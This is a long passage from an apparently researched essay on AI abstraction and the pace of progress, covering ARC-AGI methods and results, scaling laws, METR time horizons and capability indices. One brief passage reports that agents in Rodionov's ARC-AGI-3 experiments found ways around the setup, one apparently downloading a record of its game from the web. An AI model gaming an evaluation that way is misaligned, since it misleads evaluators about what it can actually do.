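Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, came closer to Gentner's definition. They invented two groups of ten entities with nothing in common except the pattern of relations within each group. A one-layer transformer learned these relations, along with most of the pairs of counterparts, and had to work out the remaining pairs. It first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two of them together, and only later managed the analogies. By that time, the vectors for the two groups had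 settled into the same arrangement, so that adding one fixed vector *f* took the model from any entity to its counterpart:

vector of counterpart ≈ vector of entity + *f*

Two maps of the same town may use different street names, but once they are drawn to the same scale and face the same way, a single shift lines up every street with its match. The researchers report similar signs of alignment in large pretrained models, where it forms from one layer to the next instead of over the course of training.

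The ability never appeared when there were only 100 kinds of relation, and in some runs the model acquired it and then lost it. Larger models were not always better, since those with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers often succeeded, while those with 64 or 512 had more trouble. Minegishi and colleagues warn that some of the larger models' failures may come from poorly chosen training settings, so these results are weak evidence that scaling will not help. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce a match based on relations alone, contrary to the claim that training does not produce this ability.

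### How far the evidence reaches

Studies of the rules that models state and studies of their internal states reach similar conclusions about the models of 2024 and 2025. The same model can contain both surface features and the intended concepts, and which of them determines the answer depends on the format. A model can also find the right concept but fail to apply it. Given pictures, o3 often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, and the models that Lee and colleagues repaired had the right relation in the wrong place. In both cases, low scores understated the model's capacity for abstraction, while o3's score on digits overstated it.

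There is much less evidence about the systems that now lead the ARC tests. No one in these studies graded rules stated by those systems, and the interventions all used models with public weights and at most 72 billion parameters. The story and picture tests both show that results from small models are a poor guide to large ones here. The nearest equivalent to a stated rule is the set of notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. The notes kept the right facts about each game, but no one has systematically compared them with the designers' concepts. Researchers could apply the ConceptARC method to these models without access to their weights, by asking for the rule, replacing the digits with symbols, and checking whether the model still states the same rule.

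## Methods proposed to supply what is missing

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet divides intelligence into acquiring abstractions and recombining them on the spot to fit a new situation. He grants that deep learning does the first passably, though with far more data than a person needs. He says it cannot do the second at all, because a trained network's weights are fixed and it can only retrieve what it has stored. As evidence, he notes that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the ARC-AGI-1 scores of models without reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%.

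He and others have proposed additions to make up for this. Researchers have since added many of them to working systems and removed some, so there is evidence about which ones matter.

### Adapting to a new problem

If fixed weights are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to let them change. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the very problem it is about to solve. Take the puzzle in which yellow fills every area that green encloses, and suppose it comes with three example pairs. Contest entries differ in the details, but a typical procedure is:

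1. The program hides the answer to one example and uses the other two as the examples, which makes a practice puzzle with a known answer. Doing this for each example in turn makes three practice puzzles.
2. It rotates and reflects each practice puzzle. There are eight possible orientations, so it now has 24. Swapping colours throughout, so that red fills the areas that blue encloses, makes thousands more.
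3. Gradient descent nudges the weights until the model does well on the practice puzzles.
4. The adjusted model solves the real test in several orientations. The program turns the answers back and picks the most common one.
5. The program restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

The second step depends on human knowledge, because someone had to decide that a puzzle still makes sense when turned on its side or recoloured.

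*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that every top entry in the 2024 ARC Prize contest adapted in some way during the test, and that the best open-source entry scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Also in 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT compared the same models with and without test-time training and found that it made them up to six times as accurate on ARC-AGI-1.

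The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team called NVARC won with 24.03%, at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. NVARC used test-time training, but it had also trained its model beforehand on many artificial puzzles, and ARC Prize says the team's system included parts based on a different method, the Tiny Recursive Model. The score therefore does not show how much test-time training contributed.

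CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, solves some puzzles by training only during the test. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone before giving its answer. It has only 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues give its score as 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet uses the broader term "test-time adaptation" for any method that works on the problem during the test, including a reasoning model's search through possible lines of thought. By that definition, o3 and its successors adapt, so general models have met the requirement, and they can apparently do so without changing their weights. Frieder's 2026 contest entry, for instance, scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 by having several agents write and test programs separately, then having another inspect and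 revise their answers.

*Deep Learning with Python* also predicted that solving ARC-AGI-2 would take something beyond the adaptation techniques of the time. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on it. AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether their newest models contain an idea that Chollet would count as new.

### Building reusable concepts

Chollet says things can be compared by overall similarity, as when someone sorts the beetles in a garden into rough types, or by exact shared structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job on different data. The second is close to Gentner's idea of analogy, and Chollet wrote that deep learning has "basically no ability" to produce abstractions of that kind.

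His remedy is program synthesis, the search for a computer program that reproduces the given examples. Two or three examples can be enough, whereas a neural network might need thousands. But the number of possible programs multiplies with each added step, so a simple search finds only short ones. Library learning is meant to keep programs short by turning recurring fragments into single operations.

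Suppose that a system has 30 basic operations and has solved three grid puzzles with these programs:

```
1.  find objects → sort by size → take the last → paint it red
2.  find objects → sort by size → take the last → crop to it
3.  find objects → sort by size → take the last → mirror it
```

The first three steps are the same each time, so the system stores them as a new operation, "largest object". The programs become:

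```
1.  largest object → paint it red
2.  largest object → crop to it
3.  largest object → mirror it
```

The three programs originally took 12 operations. They now take 9, including the 3 that define the new concept. The search shrinks much more, because 30 operations allow 30⁴ = 810,000 four-step programs, while 31 operations, counting the new concept, allow only 31² = 961 two-step programs. A fourth puzzle that involves the largest object should therefore be much quicker to solve.

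"Largest object" is a real but modest abstraction, because it keeps what the three programs share and drops what each one does with the object. It is also made entirely of operations that a person supplied, and the system could not have built it this way if nobody had written "find objects". A library can also grow too large. With 900 operations there are again 810,000 two-step programs, so the system must limit which fragments it keeps.

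The best-known program of this type is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It cycles through solving problems, looking for shared fragments in its solutions, and training a neural network to predict which operations a new problem will need. Starting from basic list operations, it built a concept for filtering a list, used that to build "maximum", used "maximum" to build "*n*th largest", and used that to sort a list.

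Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, wants to do this on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* describes a planned system that would work like a programmer. A neural network would suggest promising building blocks from a shared library, and a symbolic search would assemble them into a program for the problem. The system would then add useful new fragments to the library. The article reports no results.

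Several entrants in the 2025 contest tried parts of this idea. Eric Pang's system evolved Python programs for ARC puzzles and built a library of abstractions to guide the search. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trained a language model further on its own attempts to write programs, and ARC Prize reports that this raised open models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%. SOAR did not need a special programming language or a set of solved puzzles.

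General models now do much of this without a purpose-built system. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes two ways of getting a commercial model to write programs for the puzzles. In one, the model writes code, runs it and revises it to fix what went wrong. In the other, it must write the whole program in one attempt. In both, the model's training serves as the intuition about which programs are worth trying. Chollet expected research on guiding program search with learned intuition to grow over the next 10 to 20 years, but about a year after his prediction, coding agents were already doing a version of this search.

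The library of reusable concepts is the part that current systems have adopted least. A model that writes Python can draw on an enormous library of code, but people wrote that code. Frieder's agents save reusable scripts while they play a game, which is library learning on a small scale. Chollet has in mind a growing library of machine-made concepts, which would have to last from one problem to the next.

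### Refining an answer

People usually solve a hard puzzle by trying something, noticing what is wrong and fixing it. Chollet and colleagues call the machine version a refinement loop, in which a program generates a candidate solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the result to produce a better one. They consider it the main theme of 2025.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for a paper that year by building such a loop into a very small network. It has 7 million weights, while the language model in Frieder's entry had 176 billion before compression. TRM works with three things: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and *z*, a list of numbers that serves as scratch paper. It proceeds as follows:

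```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:    z ← network(x, y, z)
    then once:         y ← network(y, z)
```

In each round, the network updates the scratch paper several times, taking into account the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the scratch paper to revise the answer. Later rounds can correct mistakes in earlier answers. Because TRM uses the same small network in every round, it can perform many steps of computation with few weights. Having few weights also reduces the risk of memorising the training puzzles. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

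Much of the success of tiny models like TRM may come from training on the test puzzles' own examples rather than from recursion. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer without TRM's recursion that got almost the same scores, 44% and 7%. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The model learned a separate vector for each puzzle. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment.

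Refinement has a clearer effect when engineers add it to a large model. In late 2025, the company Poetiq added a refinement loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize expected commercial models to include such loops eventually. That seems to have happened quickly, since Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026 Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle.

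Reasoning models had already been refining their answers. ARC Prize quotes an example in which Claude Opus 4.5, while working on a puzzle, wrote that its current solution might not satisfy the constraints and that it needed to look again. More refinement is not always useful. On one easy puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

Vahdati and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion from the same period, but the scores do not support it. They say that every kind of system scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and infer that all of them share a fundamental weakness in combining rules. TRM's score fell by a factor of more than five, and the small transformer's by more than six. By the survey's own figures, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 93.0% to 68.8%, a factor of about 1.4, and Deep Think's score fell by even less. The drop was largest for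 the tiny specialised networks and smallest for the large general models, so it looks more like a weakness that general models were already overcoming than a limit shared by every system.

### Symbols and explicit models of the world

Critics such as Marcus have long wanted to combine neural networks with symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how well symbols work without neural networks. Its system, AlexNot, evolves programs that describe a puzzle as compactly as possible, guided by hand-written detectors for basic features.

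AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03% in 2025, but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 7.5 points. The two methods evidently solve somewhat different puzzles. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

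A more ambitious proposal is for an AI to build an explicit model of its surroundings. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* illustrates the need for one with the Sphex wasp, which drags a stunned cricket to the edge of its nest and checks inside before bringing the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a little during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, up to 40 times. A wasp with even a crude model would know that the nest was still clear. The essay argues that an AI must also be able to combine its models, because no designer could write one for every situation in advance. This plausibly explains why models are useful, but it leaves open whether engineers have to build in the ability to make them.

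Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI systems need a different kind of network. In a 2022 position paper he proposed systems that predict what will happen next in an abstract description of a scene, instead of predicting every pixel or word. Such a system could predict that a falling leaf will reach the ground without having to predict each flutter, which nobody can do. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. This was a success at transfer, but moving objects around a table is far from comparing concepts across subjects.

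Coding agents can also build a world model by writing it as a program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's models do this while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. The agent writes Python functions for what is on the screen, what each action does and what counts as winning. A checking program replays all the moves so far and reports any screen that the functions predict wrongly. The agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with simpler general rules. It plans inside its own program before it acts, and a helper program stops the plan if the real game departs from the prediction.

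In May, GPT-5.5 finished 15 of the 25 public games this way and scored 58.12%. The same model scored 0.43% in the official test, but that test used harder games and much simpler software. Rodionov discarded results from earlier versions of his setup because the agents had found ways around it. In one run, an agent appears to have worked out which game it was playing and downloaded a record of it from the web.

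The May system combined several ideas, so Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took it apart. He compared four versions:

- one that only had to describe the game in words
- one that also had to maintain a model in code
- one that also received the prompts to simplify
- one that also had to reproduce every past screen exactly, with checking programs to help

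The full version always did best with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used much more computation. The code model did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the version that used words beat the version that added code at both levels of reasoning effort. Switching to a better model or allowing more reasoning often helped more than any of the additions.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort no longer needed the full version to finish the public games. The version that used words finished every level of every game, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The full version still scored higher and could finish every level with less reasoning effort.

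All four versions could write files and run Python, and the experiment only removed the requirement to keep a model of the game in code, so it does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could do without code or symbols. The same model had scored 38.3% on these games in OpenAI's test, which supplied memory but used a different setup. Access to files and code may account for much of the difference, though Rodionov did not test this. He ran each version once per game. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, so its training data may have included material about them.

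A language model that writes a program and runs it is already a neurosymbolic system in the usual sense. The critics were right that symbols would be useful, but engineers did not have to design a special interface between the network and the symbols, because a model trained on human code can use an ordinary programming language.

### What won the 2026 contests

The ARC Prize contests show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose, a system from Tufa Labs, won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. It scored 12.58% by concentrating on actions that changed the screen, which was an efficient way to explore but involved little understanding of the games.

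The same laboratory won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, which closed on 30 June 2026, with a quite different system called The Duck. It is a general language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that treats each game as a programming problem. It can view the screen as a picture, as a grid of characters or in close-up, and it writes and runs short Python programs to choose its next move. When its memory is full, it drops the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see pictures.

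The entries in second and third place showed pictures of the game to another general model, Gemma-4-31B, and had it choose the next few moves. The runner-up, Reki, added a rule that favoured clicking on small shapes in rare colours, which look like buttons. The third, forge, could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

Tufa Labs won the main ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to results published on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year before. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a paper in which they gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

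| System | Main method | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI (2025) | Test-time training | 12.64% (private) |
| AlexNot (2026) | Symbolic search alone | 13.33% (public puzzles) |
| the ARChitects (2025) | Language model that revises its own answers | 16.53% (private) |
| NVARC (2025) | Test-time training and artificial puzzles | 24.03% (private) |
| AlexNot with NVARC (2026) | Symbols and a neural network | 31.53% (leaderboard) |
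| 76-million-weight model (2026) | Small network trained from scratch | 35.69% (leaderboard) |
| Frieder (2026) | Language model agents that write and test code | 87.22% (leaderboard) |

The puzzle sets differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the last gap is large. Frieder concludes that no single component explains a top score, and his system does include a lot of engineering, such as compression to fit a large model onto contest hardware. But like The Duck, it starts from a capable general model. Better open models were released between the two contests, and they probably explain a good part of the rise from 24% to over 85%.

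### Learning that lasts

Critics often list continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, among the things current models lack. A person who plays one of these games today will probably be better at a similar one tomorrow. A language model's weights normally stay the same between releases, so whatever it works out in a conversation is lost unless something outside the model stores it. The main obstacle to continual learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which the changes that store new knowledge can overwrite the old.

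In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material about a new text and then trains on it. This helped the model answer questions about the text without access to it. But as the researchers repeated the process with one text after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

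A model avoids this problem if it stores what it learns in a separate memory instead of in its weights. ArcMemo, by Matthew Ho and colleagues, was a runner-up for the 2025 paper prize. It has a language model write down general ideas from the puzzles it solves and look them up when it meets new ones. The model scored 7.5% higher on ARC-AGI-1 than it did without the memory. The gain is small, but the ideas did carry over from one puzzle to another.

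Memory now works well within a single game, as OpenAI showed when it tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with two general settings. But the ARC tests provide almost no evidence about learning that lasts longer. In Rodionov's experiments, for example, each game began with a new agent and an empty workspace. A system could therefore score high on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to improve from one week to the next. There is less evidence that general models have met this requirement than there is for any other in this list.

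### Learning from less data

Chollet also complained that deep learning needs far too much data. Children hear roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things and evolution has prepared them to learn, but these advantages don't obviously make up for the gap.

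The small ARC systems are partly attempts to close this gap. Vakde is testing how much an ordinary transformer can learn from about 1,000 puzzles, without a pretrained language model or artificial puzzles. So far, his system has scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. By contrast, Vahdati and colleagues say that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The 76-million-weight model in the 2026 contest raised the ARC-AGI-2 score for training from scratch to 35.69%, which is higher than NVARC's score but still far below those of systems built on large language models.

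However, a model that learns inefficiently in training can still learn efficiently afterwards. GPT-6 Astra usually finished a level of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person, so it needed less experience of an unfamiliar game than people did. But it started with far more prior experience, and Chollet's definition of intelligence counts prior knowledge and practice against a system. By that definition, it might still be much less intelligent than a person who played equally well. For someone who wants a new problem solved, the number of attempts the model needs at that problem matters more than the amount of training it needed beforehand. Inefficient training is a handicap mainly in subjects where there is little to train on.

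## Measurements of the pace of progress

Much of the talk of a slowdown began with scaling laws. Marcus argued in 2022 that these laws might stop holding. A scaling law predicts shrinking returns even while it holds, so critics and developers could look at the same curve and disagree about whether AI had stalled.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then built:

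loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.936.

Halving the part of the loss due to size means doubling *N*^0.34, which takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many weights. Chinchilla would need 538 billion weights, and its total loss would fall from 1.936 to 1.895, or about 2%. The next halving would take 4.1 trillion weights and lower the loss by only another 0.02. Halving the part due to data takes 12 times as much text. Computation grows with *N* × *D*, so halving both parts takes about 91 times as much computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted the data in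 2024 and got different constants, but the factor for size hardly changed, at 7.3.

These diminishing returns were predictable from the formula in 2022. Progress would hit a wall in the stronger sense if the loss fell by less than the formula predicts.

### Small gains in prediction, large gains in ability

A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, partly because useful tasks have many steps. For example, a single mistake might ruin a task that takes 50 steps.

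| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |

Each halving removes fewer mistakes than the one before, yet it adds more to the success rate. (Real models can also notice a mistake and go back, so the table only illustrates the principle.)

The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which any decent model can predict. In a page of algebra, only a few tokens depend on getting the algebra right. A model can improve greatly on those few while its average loss hardly changes.

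*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's own models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability given to the right next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not what a model with that loss can do, so they did not show in advance that new mathematics would arrive at 0.76.

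### Why many people saw a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a lecture that December he said pretraining would end because "we have but one internet".

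Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use them all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the part of its loss due to limited data would take almost 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the estimated supply.

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI's reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since compared these models, using losses from OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 work on scaling laws that Marcus criticised.

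| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower text-prediction loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and it scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so more pretraining still helped. But o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. More pretraining had become a worse use of money than what OpenAI did to o1 and o3 after pretraining.

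Many people had expected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model "a small step for intelligence". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it should complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate for o3 was 1 hour 32 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3. A forum user, tdko, took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario that projected a horizon of 4 hours at that success rate by the end of 2025.

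At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that horizons might reach 8 hours by August. They didn't, so in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. But he did not think that progress had slowed. He estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, though a single jump with o3 might explain the difference. He took this as evidence against the idea that AI had hit the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4.

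Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double every 170 days from then on. At that rate, the longest horizon would have been about 5 hours in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours. Some of the gap is due to METR changing its set of tasks in between, but Greenblatt's forecast was evidently too cautious.

### What happened to pretraining

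OpenAI's figures show that the 2024 reports were right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the exception of GPT-4.5.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory.

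There are several reasons to be cautious about the sevenfold figure. It rests on 13 models and one modest collection of OpenAI's own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which might distort the early part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

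The drop may also have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects OpenAI catching up and should end. This is plausible, and it would mean the plateau came from a problem at one company rather than a limit of the method. Both explanations count against a permanent limit on progress.

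### METR's time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *s* says how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer:

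chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*]

For GPT-5, *h* was 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon of 25 minutes implies that *s* was about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 about an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These are averages over different kinds of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

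A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The people timed were new to each task, and an employee who already knows the code might need far less time, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire two hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels. It says it did not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. A few early points on an S-curve are consistent with almost any ceiling, so METR's data cannot show where one might be.

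METR's measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Exact doubling times for 2026 are therefore doubtful, but this is because the best models had become too capable for the test, which would not have happened if the field had stalled.

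Another weakness is that a computer can mark the tasks automatically, which isn't true of most work. METR found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In November it released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker wherever a task called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone claiming that progress in judgement has or hasn't stalled would need earlier scores on such tasks for comparison.

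### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first every model fails them, and soon afterwards every good model passes, so none of them can show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model *m* has an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and that

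score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α says how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one two units better scores 88%. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both.

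The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The method does not force the trend to be straight or to rise. Ho and colleagues found that the pace increased in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, although their detector also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI, which keeps the index up to date, found a similar change in later data, with growth in the last two years almost twice that of the two years before. It also noted a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons.

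The two measures also give similar time horizons for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability, *C*, into a time horizon in minutes, exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58). For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

The agreement between the two measures would mean less if they shared a fault. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. The step from 50% to 73% equals the step from 73% to 88% only because of the formula. Developers also train for the kinds of task that fill benchmarks, so both measures might have risen faster in 2024 without a matching gain in general ability. These objections are sound, and they apply equally to claims that GPT-5 was a small step. They weaken claims about exact rates of progress more than the observation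 that models kept passing tests that previous ones had failed.

Epoch AI found one measure on which progress had not sped up, an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted the index best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have done little to train models for those conditions. This suggests that the acceleration of 2024 was narrower than the main index implies, although models still improved steadily on WeirdML.

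The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's version of the index rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line bends. The growth rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the bend is placed at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it is placed at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, scored within about a point of the old trend.

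In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks that the whole history consists of the same kind of speedup at two companies. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the rate for Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company's trend line was roughly straight before and after its speedup. If so, the rate for the field will become steady unless somebody finds another improvement of that size.

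### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 very hard questions that academics submitted, on subjects from classics to chemistry. Each question has a short answer that a computer can check. Long Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in a January 2025 paper and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

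The improvement is huge, but a little smaller than the gap between the two scores. Fable 5.2 used tools, while the models of early 2025 did not. The makers had also kept only questions that the leading models of the day got wrong, which made low first scores and part of the early rise inevitable. Some of the official answers were also faulty. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of those in chemistry and biology.

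The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, so the high scores don't depend on the bad questions. The exam mostly tests expert knowledge and the ability to reason with it, so it is a good check on whether systems have stopped improving at academic problems, but not on whether they can learn something new.

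### Where the gains came from

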